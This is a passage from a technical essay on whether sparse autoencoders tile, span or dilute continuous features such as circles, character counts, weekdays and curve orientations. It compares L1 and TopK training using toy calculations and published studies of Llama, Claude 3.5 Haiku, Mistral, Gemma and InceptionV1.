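cos φ > b/t.

If every point has the same radius, training can make the arc arbitrarily narrow by adjusting b. If the radius varies, the arc's width varies with it. The table gives the angle on either side of the atom within which a latent fires.

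| Radius | Ideal code, 24 atoms | One layer, b = 0.87 | One layer, b = 0.4 | Signed basis, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.2° | never fires | 37° | 84° |
| 1 | 14.6° | 30° | 66° | 87° |
| 2 | 14.8° | 64° | 78° | 89° |

With ideal codes, the arcs hardly change with radius. With a one-layer encoder, a latent that covers 30° on either side at radius 1 does not fire at radius 0.5 and covers more than twice the angle at radius 2. To fire at radius 0.5, a latent needs a threshold below 0.5, but then its arc at radius 2 extends at least 75° to either side, which is too wide to be much of a tile.

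A second problem is that the reconstruction's length grows faster than the input's, because a larger radius makes each latent more active and causes more latents to fire. In a ring of very many latents that all have b = 0.4, with their activations scaled by the common factor that minimises the loss, a point at radius 0.5 is reconstructed with length 0.08 and a point at radius 2 with length 2.16. The mean loss is 0.184, which is worse than the 0.154 of a signed basis with only four latents.

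Lower thresholds help only a little. If all latents in the ring share a threshold, the best value is about 0.12, which gives a loss of about 0.152. A one-layer encoder therefore gains about 1% from tiling the shell, whereas ideal codes would gain about 20%. A gain this small would look like a plateau on a scaling curve. JumpReLU latents would have a similar problem, because they also fire when a linear function of x exceeds a fixed threshold.

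A figure from Bhalla and colleagues fits this account. They coloured points in the space around a manifold by the latent that responded most strongly. The boundaries between the coloured regions were linear for autoencoders with an L1 penalty and set by angle for those with a TopK limit. A linear boundary need not pass through the origin, so a point can cross it just by moving further out, whereas a boundary set by angle is the same at every radius.

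The encoder explanation is still an inference. The estimate above is for two dimensions, and it assumes that each encoder direction matches its atom and that all latents share a threshold and a scale. Another arrangement might do better. Training could also have failed to find a better dictionary. A ReLU latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so a signed basis with dead spare latents could persist even where a padded basis would be unstable under Dalili and Mahdavi's ideal codes. But the same training procedure found tilings on hollow spheres, so a failure of training would have to depend on the varying radius.

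A direct test would be to train a dictionary on the same shell with the same penalty, but replace the one-layer encoder with an iterative solver that finds near-ideal codes. If the dictionary then tiled, the one-layer encoder had prevented it, but the explanation would be wrong if the loss still levelled off at 2d. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

The closest work is on the *amortisation gap*, the loss from computing codes in one pass instead of optimising them for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a known drawback of the autoencoder's design. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder with a single linear layer and a nonlinearity can recover every sparse code when there are more latents than dimensions. This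 worst-case result allows an encoder to succeed on most inputs, so it doesn't settle what happens on a shell.

Two experiments measure the gap on synthetic data made from separate directions, with no manifolds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses data with 768 dimensions and 3,072 true atoms, of which about 60 are active at a time. It kept a trained dictionary fixed and optimised the code afresh for each sample, which brought the coefficients closer to the true ones.

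*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar replacement. It froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA, a standard iterative method for L1 problems. The resulting systems still did worse than one that had used FISTA while learning its own dictionary. Most of the shortfall came from the atoms, which had adapted to a poor encoder during training. A test on the shell would therefore need to use the iterative solver from the first training step, because better codes can't turn a signed basis that has already been learned into a tiling.

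## Does a TopK limit force tiling?

An L1 penalty favours extra atoms when they reduce total activation, but a TopK limit does not penalise activation. Whether it forces tiling depends on how many latents it leaves for a feature, compared with the dimension d of the feature's subspace. If fewer than d latents can fire, the autoencoder needs many atoms to reconstruct the feature closely at every point. If d or more can fire, a basis reconstructs the feature exactly, so extra atoms cannot reduce the reconstruction error.

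### A circle with one latent or two

Suppose the unit circle is the only feature and k = 1. The autoencoder can then output only points on the rays along its atoms. For a point at angle δ from the nearest atom, the best activation is cos δ, which leaves an error of length sin δ. With n equally spaced atoms, δ is at most π/n, and the mean squared error is

1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n).

| Latents on the circle | Mean squared error, k = 1 | Worst error, k = 1 |
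|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.383 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 0.131 |
| 32 | 0.0032 | 0.098 |

At k = 1, only one latent may fire at a time, so the four latents that span the plane lose 18% of the signal. Keeping the error below 0.1 at every point requires shattering the feature into 32 latents, each firing on its own arc of about 11°.

A one-layer encoder can do this. If each encoder direction matches its atom, the encoder computes the cosine of the angle between the point and every atom. The nearest atom has the largest cosine, which is also the correct activation.

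With k = 2, the latents pointing east, north, west and south reconstruct the circle exactly, since no more than two are ever active. Three atoms 120° apart could also reconstruct it with ideal codes, but a one-layer encoder can't compute those codes because each latent's correct activation is a different linear function of the input on either side of its atom.

The same holds in higher dimensions. At most d of the 2d latents in a signed basis are active at once, so the critical budget is k = d even though activations can't be negative.

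### How fast the number of atoms grows

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general bound for budgets below d. They take a feature whose activation vectors have length t and fill at least a small patch of the sphere of that radius in a d-dimensional subspace. Every vector must lie within ε of the span of at most k atoms. For k < d and small enough ε, the number of atoms N then satisfies

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

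where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch, but not on ε.

The proof compares areas. The span of k atoms is a k-dimensional subspace, and the points on the sphere within ε of it form a band whose area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). N atoms form at most kN^k sets of k or fewer, so their bands can cover the patch only if N^k (ε/t)^(d−k) exceeds some constant. Solving for N gives the bound.

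For the whole unit circle with k = 1, the constant is 1, so an error of 0.1 requires at least 10 atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative coefficients, so each atom covers a line rather than a ray. The true minimum is 16 lines, which correspond to the 32 rays in the table.

How steeply the requirement rises depends on how far the budget falls short. The next table shows how the bound for a 16-dimensional feature changes when the permitted error becomes ten times smaller.

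| Latents allowed (k) | Exponent | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10¹⁵ times |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 8 | 1 | 10 times |
| 12 | 1/3 | 2.2 times |
| 15 | 1/15 | 1.2 times |
| 16 or more | – | a basis is exact |

A budget one or two short of d is therefore a much smaller problem than a budget of one.

The bound applies to features that fill a patch of a sphere, but many continuous features are only curves. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single number, represented along a curve that spans about six dimensions. For a full sphere in six-dimensional space with k = 1, a tenfold reduction in error multiplies the bound by 100,000. For the same reduction, a smooth curve needs only about ten times as many latents, because they only have to cover its length. The number of latents still grows as the permitted error shrinks, so tiling remains necessary, but that number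 depends far less on d.

The theorem also concerns the worst point, whereas training minimises the average error. An autoencoder can keep the average error low by using a signed basis and dropping the smallest coordinates. If the activation vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in 16 dimensions, the eight smallest coordinates carry only about 7% of the squared length on average, so a budget of eight would leave a mean error of about 7% with just 32 latents. Whether an autoencoder tiles to remove the remaining error depends on what else it could do with latents beyond those 32.

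In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and budgets (k) from 4 to 256 on data with only one feature present at a time. Each feature was a round Gaussian cloud in a 128-dimensional space, and the five clouds had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The error on a cloud fell below 20% of its variance only when k exceeded the cloud's dimension.

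This agrees with the critical budget, but the geometry allows a better result. In a round Gaussian cloud, the largest third of the coordinates hold about 80% of the variance, so a signed basis could have reached the 20% mark with k near d/3. Reconstructing each cloud's separate centre uses part of the budget, but even so, the trained autoencoders probably did not find a basis and keep its largest coordinates.

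### When the budget is large enough

At k = d, a one-layer encoder gives spanning a small advantage. Suppose k = 2 and the encoder directions match the 24 atoms spaced 15° apart, with one common scale and no biases. The two nearest latents fire at almost equal strength wherever the input lies between them, so the output points roughly at the middle of the gap. The mean squared error is 0.0055, barely below the 0.0057 for k = 1, while the four-latent basis has no error even without biases. Learned biases could sharpen the tiles on a circle of fixed radius.

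With a larger budget, this advantage can disappear. Suppose 12 of the same 24 atoms can fire at once. At almost every point x, exactly 12 atoms have a positive dot product with x, and the sum of those atoms, each multiplied by its dot product, is 6x. Dividing every activation by six makes the reconstruction perfect. Each latent now fires over half the circle, and the dictionary uses 24 latents to reach the same zero error as the four-latent basis, which is an extreme form of dilution.

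A TopK autoencoder also tends to activate as many latents as its limit allows. Hindupur and colleagues found that their TopK autoencoders activated the same number of latents on every cloud, whatever its dimension, while their ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no fixed limit, adjusted the number to some extent. A limit that suits a 62-dimensional feature is about ten times too large for a six-dimensional one.

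Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 256 latents and k = 4 on their circle, sphere and helix. The circle spans two dimensions and the other two shapes span three, so a signed basis would have fit within the budget each time. The autoencoders still tiled all three shapes, as the ReLU autoencoders had.

The width of the dictionary helps explain this. With 256 atoms evenly spaced on a circle, the error from tiling is about 0.00005 of the signal, far below the 5% noise that Dalili and Mahdavi added. The exact solution is barely better than the tiled one, so the details of training determine which is learned, and they plausibly favour tiles. Atoms start in random directions, and an input's reconstruction error updates only the latents selected on that input. An atom that starts near one stretch of the circle is selected for inputs there, and training then improves its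 fit to them. This mechanism is a conjecture, and Dalili and Mahdavi note that their analysis does not establish that TopK training must split features.

### A budget shared by every feature

Because all the features on an input share the budget, reconstructing them exactly with signed bases may need as many active latents as the sum of their dimensions. A budget of 64 is more than enough for one circle, but an input with 20 circles and 30 single directions requires 70 active latents.

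The shortage of slots affects high-dimensional features more, because they spread their strength over many small coordinates. A one-dimensional feature of strength 1 has a single activation of 1, whereas a 16-dimensional feature of the same strength has coordinates of typical size 0.25. When slots run out, TopK drops the smaller coordinates first.

Dalili and Mahdavi extend their bound to inputs with several features and noise. The formula is the same, but with a larger ε to allow for noise and for overlap between the feature subspaces. But the extension requires the budget for the whole input to be smaller than the dimension of one feature, so it does not cover a budget that is large enough for each feature alone but too small for all of them together.

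To examine that situation, they created 256 features with 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, all with the same average squared length, and added four on each input with 1% noise. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents and a budget of either 64 or 32 active latents. Four features of up to 16 dimensions each need at most 64, so the larger budget always suffices. If all sizes are equally common, four features need about 33 on average, so the smaller budget is too small for roughly half the inputs.

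For each feature, they projected every atom's contribution onto the feature's known subspace and counted the atoms that made up 90% of the total squared length. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Dimension of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms used, k = 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Atoms used, k = 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
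| Variance explained, k = 64 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, k = 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

With the larger budget, every count is close to 2d, the size of a signed basis. These autoencoders apparently learned to span their features, which is some of the clearest evidence that TopK training doesn't always produce tiling. Unlike the circle experiment, this one had no latents to spare. Signed bases for all 256 features would take a little over 4,096 latents, whereas the circle experiment had 256 latents and a signed basis for the circle needs only four.

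With the smaller budget, the 16-dimensional features went from 32 atoms each to 647, while the four-dimensional ones stayed at eight. Many of the 647 atoms must count towards several features at once, so they aren't tiles dedicated to one feature. Even if only one feature in 16 has 16 dimensions, the counts for those features add up to more than 10,000, and the dictionary has only 4,096 latents. The autoencoder no longer represents the 16-dimensional features compactly, and it doesn't tile them accurately either, since it explains less than half their variance.

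The budget did not force an outcome this bad either. Even with four 16-dimensional features present, a dictionary that kept its signed bases and used only the largest half of the 64 coordinates would preserve about 93% of the variance, if the coordinates are roughly Gaussian. That estimate ignores the overlap between subspaces, which makes a one-layer encoder's readings noisy, but 93% is far above 47%. The tighter budget seems to have led training to a poor dictionary when a much better one was possible.

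### When a basis is already in the dictionary

The researchers at Goodfire who defined capture, shattering and dilution also proved a theorem about when capture is guaranteed. It concerns a manifold in a d-dimensional subspace and makes three assumptions:

- The dictionary contains d atoms that span exactly this subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute cosine above μ, where μ < 1/(2d − 1).
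- The autoencoder reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most some small δ.

Those d atoms alone then reconstruct the manifold with an error proportional to δ, because any accurate code must be close to the one that uses only those atoms. When atoms are nearly perpendicular, other atoms can't combine to approximate a point in the subspace, so the total activation outside the group must be small. The codes come from orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised procedure that repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what is left of the input.

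For a circle, the condition requires the absolute cosine between any two atoms to be below 1/3, so their lines must be more than 70.5° apart. Only two such lines fit in a plane. The two basis atoms therefore leave no room for a third, so the proof excludes tiling by assumption. The condition also excludes the four-latent signed basis, because the east and west atoms have an absolute cosine of 1. Large dictionaries are unlikely to meet the condition. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of almost 0.4.

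The theorem's other limitation is that it assumes a finished dictionary. It gives conditions under which an autoencoder that has a basis will use it, but doesn't establish whether training produces one. Dalili and Mahdavi showed that, under an L1 penalty, ideal codes make a padded basis unstable. There is no comparable result for TopK in either direction, so the evidence has to come from training runs.

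### What happens as the budget grows

The same team trained TopK autoencoders with nine budgets, from k = 3 to k = 25, on data built from known manifolds. They used six variants each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred all 48 manifolds, scaled them to the same average size and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. Every dictionary had 512 latents.

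According to Goodfire's summary, an autoencoder passes through all three regimes as the number of active directions increases. The smallest numbers give tiling, intermediate numbers give the best capture, and the largest give dilution.

The team scored capture by choosing about d atoms for a manifold, erasing all other activations, and measuring how much of the manifold's variance the remaining code reconstructed. They report that this score peaks near k = 4, which is surprising. The manifolds have between one and four dimensions, with a mean of about 2.6, so four of them need ten or eleven coordinates. But k = 4 allows only one active latent per manifold on average, and one latent at a time can't span a circle.

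Part of the explanation may be that the score is biased against non-negative codes. When four latents represent a circle perfectly, the selection picks one atom per dimension, say east and north, and drops west and south. This removes half of the variance, so the score is 0.5. A circle cut into ten tiles at k = 1 scores about 0.2 with two atoms, and the diluted circle with 12 of 24 latents active scores about 0.15. The score therefore need not be high at its peak, and a moderate score does not rule out spanning.

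These figures don't remove the discrepancy. If the autoencoders had learned signed bases once the budget reached ten or so, the score should have peaked there. The peak at k = 4 suggests that dilution had already begun by a budget of ten, with each manifold's code spread over more latents than its dimension requires. In the same experiment, the groups of related latents are clearest between k = 8 and k = 16, which fits the count of coordinates better. The best budget differs between the two measures, so the peak at k = 4 is weak evidence for a general rule such as one latent per active feature.

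The largest budgets are more informative. The dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to about 126, just under the space's 128. Random subspaces of that total size are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear encoder can read each manifold's coordinates without interference from the others. About 252 latents would give every manifold a signed basis, and four manifolds never need more than 16 active latents. At k = 16 and above, there is therefore an almost exact spanning solution that uses half of the dictionary and only a one-layer encoder. The team nevertheless found dilution at the largest budgets, so a TopK limit that permits spanning is evidently not enough to produce spanning.

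### Does the radius matter?

Michaud and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders, trained with an L1 penalty, stopped tiling when the radius varied, probably because a one-layer encoder has fixed thresholds. TopK has no fixed threshold. Doubling the length of x doubles every dot product with the encoder directions and leaves their order unchanged. If the encoder has no biases, or the same bias for every latent, TopK selects the same k latents at every radius. With 24 atoms on a circle and k = 1, the relative error is 0.57% at both radius 0.5 and radius 2.

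Hindupur and colleagues derive the same property in general terms. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires in a region bounded by a flat surface, whereas a TopK latent fires in a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin. They also trained autoencoders on six clusters in a plane, spaced 60° apart and alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. They scored how well latents detected a cluster, where 1 is perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a distant cluster but no more than 0.5 for a near one, because any straight boundary that included the near cluster also included others. TopK latents scored about the same on both, but not very high on either.

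So varying radius may not stop a TopK autoencoder from tiling. This is an inference from how TopK ranks latents. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK, and Hindupur and colleagues used separate clusters, not a continuous feature. If k is at least d, the signed basis is also exact at every radius, so the argument removes an obstacle to tiling but gives no reason to expect it.

A feature's radius could still affect how many latents it gets in two cases. When an input contains several features, one with a small radius has small activations and loses slots to stronger ones. With BatchTopK, features compete for slots across all the inputs in a batch, so even a feature that is alone on its input gets more latents when it is strong than when it is weak.

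## Do autoencoders trained on real networks tile continuous features?

Nobody knows a real network's true features in advance, so researchers pick a concept that should be continuous, give the network inputs that run through its values, and record which latents fire. Bhalla and colleagues ran the broadest study of this kind, testing nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Nine concepts in Llama

They trained five types of autoencoder on activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. The types were L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, a version of BatchTopK in which the first part of the dictionary must also work without the rest. The main analysis covers only the 16 of the 25 listed dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

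The inputs for six of the concepts came from sentence templates. One was temperature, with 150 sentences such as "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The other five were ages, years, weekdays, colours (given as hex codes) and places (given as coordinates). For formality, sentence length and political leaning, the inputs were varied sentences with no common template. The activation always came from the last token.

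For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the set reconstructed the concept. A spanning dictionary should need about d latents, or up to 2d for a signed basis. On average over concepts and dictionaries, reconstruction kept improving until well past d. They conclude that these autoencoders are in the dilution regime and do not tile cleanly.

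The late levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because this procedure is biased against signed bases, as it was in the synthetic tests. Once it has picked the east and north atoms of a circle, no variance is left in the plane, so it will pick any atom that accounts for a little noise before it picks west and south. A good signed basis could therefore also level off late.

The average also hides any difference between L1 and TopK dictionaries. For the three concepts without a template, the last activation also depends on everything else in the sentence, so reconstructing it may take many latents for reasons unrelated to formality or length.

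How each latent responds to each value is more direct evidence. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each autoencoder's top ten latents against the year, and found that they rose and fell smoothly over limited, overlapping ranges. For weekdays, the latent with the strongest response changed from day to day. Neither pattern looks like spanning, in which a small set of latents would jointly represent the whole concept.

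For the years, though, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. A final-digit latent fired on every tenth year, such as 1907, 1917 and 1927, so it didn't cover a continuous stretch of time. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as lying on a helix. If one turn of the helix takes ten years, the final digit gives the angle and the decade gives the height, and the latents tile each of these separately. About 30 latents would then be enough for the 199 years in the test.

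A simpler explanation is the way Llama's tokenizer splits numbers. It groups up to three digits at a time from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". The prompt was "The date is" followed by the year, so the last token was the final digit alone. A latent that fires every ten years may simply detect the token "7", and a decade latent may detect that "198" came just before the last token.

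### Counting characters in a line

Token detectors can't explain how a network represents the number of characters since the last line break, because that number isn't written in any token. Gurnee and colleagues looked for latents that track this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million latents.

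They averaged every latent's activation at each character count and found ten latents with smooth response curves that varied strongly with the count. Each is active over a limited range, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. The ranges widen as the count increases, and at most counts two latents are active. Reconstructing the activations from these ten latents alone gives a curve very close to the true averages, with slight kinks near the atoms.

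Judged by these response curves, the latents tile the character count. The character-count curve spans about six dimensions, so a signed basis would need 12 latents, with up to six active at once. The tiling uses ten, with two or three active at once, so here it is the more compact description and does not waste latents.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the six-dimensional subspace. They deleted the main directions of the curve from one early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting random directions. Deleting the curve's directions did serious damage only where the next token was a line break.

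In a second test, they took a sentence that was 42 characters into its line and replaced its position in the subspace with the average position for a different character count. They did this at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

These tests show that the subspace matters, but not that the network works with ten separate pieces. A later step suggests that the network uses the curve as a whole. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates the curve for character counts relative to a similar curve for line widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One linear map does this for every count, which would be hard to describe in terms of ten unrelated detectors.

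Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar tiles, so a larger dictionary did not keep dividing the curve more finely. Some latents did split, but the extra ones encode a second variable rather than a more precise position. For example, three latents cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line.

### Months in Mistral and curves in InceptionV1

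Dalili and Mahdavi examined how a public autoencoder with 65,536 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, represents the months. They kept the 77 latents that fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. They then found which of these latents contributed most at each point on the ring of months. Twelve latents covered the whole ring and supplied 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names.

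This is far more than the handful of latents a basis needs. But there are also 12 months, so the dominant latents could be one detector for each name. The other 65 could include detectors for a month in a particular context, such as a date at the top of a news report. Those detectors would resemble the character-count latents that depend on line width, and would not be finer tiles of the year.

The orientation of a curve in an image is a better test because it can take any angle. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a well-known family of curve-detecting neurons in its early layers. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) plotted responses to synthetic curves at all orientations. Each neuron fired for a narrow range of angles, and the family as a whole missed some angles. The latents of a TopK autoencoder also fired for narrow ranges, but they covered most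 of the angles the neurons missed.

A different method, which switches whole groups of 16 directions on and off together, needed only one group to represent curves of all orientations. As a curve turned through 360°, parts of this group's output went through one, two and three full cycles, accounting for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. Each part occupies a plane, so six dimensions hold 89% of the variance.

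Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of latents is an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. The single group shows that one subspace can hold the whole feature. But InceptionV1's own neurons also tile orientation, even though the network was trained without a penalty on active neurons. An autoencoder trained on such a layer could learn tiles just by keeping its latents close to the neurons.

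The neurons could also account for the two-cycle and three-cycle parts. If many neurons have the same response curve, centred on evenly spaced angles, their joint output splits into a series of such parts. A broad cosine-shaped response would produce only the one-cycle part, and narrower responses add more of the two-cycle and three-cycle parts. The smooth manifold and the narrow detectors may therefore be two descriptions of the same activity.

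### Looking for near-identical neighbours

If an autoencoder tiles a feature finely, neighbouring latents point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the typical latent had a closer neighbour than it would have among random directions, but few latents had a nearly identical one.

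In some of the dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 latents. In every case the neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that training may have begun to tile some feature with these latents and then shut down the surplus ones.

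They found the opposite in InceptionV1, where a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents in an L1 autoencoder had a very high cosine similarity with another latent. Some of these could be finely spaced tiles, since the layer they used contains the curve detectors, but they could also be duplicates. An L1 penalty is the same for one latent with an activation of 1 as for two identical latents with activations of 0.5 each, so removing copies doesn't reduce it. Comparing the images that activate each pair would help to distinguish tiles from duplicates, because duplicates activate on the same images while tiles activate on neighbouring orientations.

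The Gemma result rules out only very fine tiling. When n atoms are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine between neighbours is cos(360°/n).

| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 0.966 |
| 26 | 0.971 |
| 48 | 0.991 |

Neighbouring latents on a circle can all have cosines above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them, so that threshold would miss seven weekday latents or 12 month latents. Neighbouring tiles can be even further apart if the curve twists through more than two dimensions, as the character count curve does.

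Dalili and Mahdavi used a looser criterion and found modest redundancy. In the Mistral autoencoder, they formed clusters by linking pairs of atoms with a cosine of at least 0.5. For each cluster of more than three atoms, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median cluster had 1.67 atoms per dimension. For GPT-2, where they used another clustering method, the median was 2.18.

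For comparison, 24 tiles on a circle would score 12. Even linearly independent atoms with equal pairwise cosines would score between 1.25 and 1.5, because the measure ignores a fifth of the variance. The typical cluster is therefore not a finely tiled circle, although a few tiled features could exist without changing the median.

### Does the varying radius prevent tiling?

The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in radius. The circles' main direction of variation is an intensity, which shows up as distance from the centre, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. Some of this variation may come from the autoencoder, because they plotted reconstructions from groups of latents, not raw activations. If the representations themselves do vary in radius, this matters because varying the radius stopped the toy autoencoders of Michaud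 and colleagues from tiling.

The latents in Llama and Mistral look much more local than the signed basis we would expect for the weekdays if the toy result carried over. One possible reason is that TopK autoencoders, unlike those in the toy experiment, can select the same latents at every radius. But TopK selection can't explain the month latents in the Mistral autoencoder, which used ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in the toy experiment.

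Treating the weekdays as separate categories explains the difference better. Seven words that each vary in intensity form seven rays from a common point. A dictionary with one latent per ray then has the lowest L1 penalty of any accurate dictionary, whatever the range of radii. The thick shell in the toy experiment had points in every direction, so a small set of rays could not cover it.

### One latent per word may be correct

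A latent for Monday is a fault only if Monday is an arbitrary segment of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues note that the weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a 12-sided figure, with nothing in between. They looked for intermediate positions by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day was closer to the day before, and the late version was closer to the day after.

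This suggests that the network can place times between the days, but the plot doesn't show whether irrelevant phrases would move the activation just as far.

When Bhalla and colleagues steered a model by moving its activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. This does not establish that the feature is continuous, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so small enough steps between any two unrelated words would also change the probabilities gradually. A sensible intermediate answer, such as "warm" between "cold" and "hot", would be better evidence.

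Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different types and found that their atoms matched poorly overall, but their patterns of activation matched well on inputs from a single concept. On a perfectly uniform circle, the position of the first tile is arbitrary, so separate training runs should put their boundaries in different places. The matching activations suggest that some boundary positions fit the data better than others. Separate words would create such positions, but so could other irregularities in the data.

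The concepts differ a great deal in how well they can separate tiling from a list of categories:

| Concept | Could detectors for words or tokens explain the latents? |
|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Yes, each value has its own name |
| Years | Yes, the last token is the final digit |
| Temperature and age | Partly; each number is a token, but the activation comes from a later one |
| Colour | Partly; hue is continuous, but the prompt leads up to a colour name |
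| Character count | No, the text never states it |
| Curve orientation | No, but the network's neurons already tile it |

The character count is the fairest test. It is a whole number, but a classifier trained to read it from the activations is typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart. The latents cover ranges of 20 characters or more, which don't match any word or category in the text. This is good evidence that a dictionary trained on a real network can tile a continuous feature. Colour would be the best of the Llama concepts to study next, especially with hues that lack a common name.

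### What would a control look like?

Even for the character count, finding local latents doesn't show that the dictionary's sparsity rule caused them. The dictionary also had millions of spare latents and an encoder with thresholds, and either of these might produce narrow responses. InceptionV1's neurons have thresholds and tile orientation without a sparsity penalty. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that tile the number of characters remaining in a line by responding most strongly at different distances from its end. These heads are not part of any sparse dictionary.

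To isolate the effect of the sparsity rule, an experiment has to change only that rule. A researcher could train several dictionaries of the same width on the same activations, lowering λ in steps to zero, and measure the range of character counts that each latent covers. If the penalty causes the tiling, the ranges should widen as it weakens. For TopK, the researcher would raise k instead. A second series with a fixed penalty and different widths would show how much the spare latents contribute to the tiling.

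Dalili and Mahdavi did the first kind of comparison on synthetic data, where halving the budget at a fixed width greatly increased the number of atoms involved in 16-dimensional features. For a real network, Bhalla and colleagues already have some of the dictionaries needed, trained on the same Llama activations with three values of λ and three budgets. Reporting their results separately for each setting would be a useful start, although none of the settings removes the sparsity rule.

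Planting artificial features would solve the problem of categories, which varying the penalty does not. A researcher could choose a random plane in Llama's activation space and, on 1% of tokens, add a point from a circle in that plane, with a random angle and a realistic spread of strengths. In another plane, the added points would come from only seven fixed angles. Seven latents would correctly describe the second plane, but any division of the first into separate latents would come from the autoencoder, because the angles there have no gaps. Training on these activations at several penalties and widths would show whether the penalty or the width makes the latents narrow when all the other features of a real network are present. None of the studies described here included such a control.

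## Does merging the latents afterwards recover the subspace?

If an autoencoder has tiled a continuous feature, a researcher can try to recover the feature by merging its latents, but must first work out which latents belong together. Deleting the feature from the network requires only the subspace, while reading its value, such as which day of the week a sentence mentions, also requires the activation's position within the subspace.

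### Eight tiles on a circle

Suppose an autoencoder represents the unit circle with eight latents whose atoms point every 45°. Each latent fires only within 22.5° of its atom, so exactly one is active at any point. All eight atoms lie in the plane of the circle and together have rank 2, so merging them recovers the plane exactly. Any two atoms that don't point in opposite directions would also recover it.

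A point's position is harder to recover. If the point has radius r and lies at an angle ψ from the centre of its tile, the best activation for the active latent is r cos ψ, a single number that can't determine both r and ψ. An activation of 0.924 could come from a point at radius 1 on the edge of the tile, or from a point at radius 0.924 in the centre. Even if every point has radius 1, the cosine is the same for ψ and −ψ, so the activation gives the angular distance from the centre of the tile but not the side. Decoding the merged group turns the circle into eight short radial segments, each running from radius 0.924 to 1. This reconstruction still accounts for 95% of the variance, but the angle of the active atom typically differs from the point's true angle by 13°.

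Overlapping tiles preserve a point's position. If each latent fires within 45° of its atom, two latents are active almost everywhere, and their activations determine the point's radius and angle. For example, the point at 10° is the sum of 0.81 times the atom at 0° and 0.25 times the atom at 45°.

A one-layer encoder whose directions match its atoms would instead produce 0.98 and 0.82. The decoder then adds too much of the second atom, and its output points to about 20°. The original point can still be recovered from the two activations. They are its components along two known directions, so solving two equations gives 10° and radius 1. A merged group may therefore need a new readout, fitted to its activations, in place of its original decoder.

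### Going back to the original activation

A researcher can also use the latents only to find the plane, then project the original activation vector onto it. For a circle on its own, this recovers every position exactly, even if the tiles don't overlap. In a real layer, the projection also includes parts of other features, because most of them have some component in the plane.

If 64 other features are present, each of strength 1 and in a random direction, their interference shifts the apparent angle by about √(64/4096) radians, or 7°, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, like those of Llama-3.1-8B. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the shift is about 17°, which is larger than the 13° error from just identifying the active tile.

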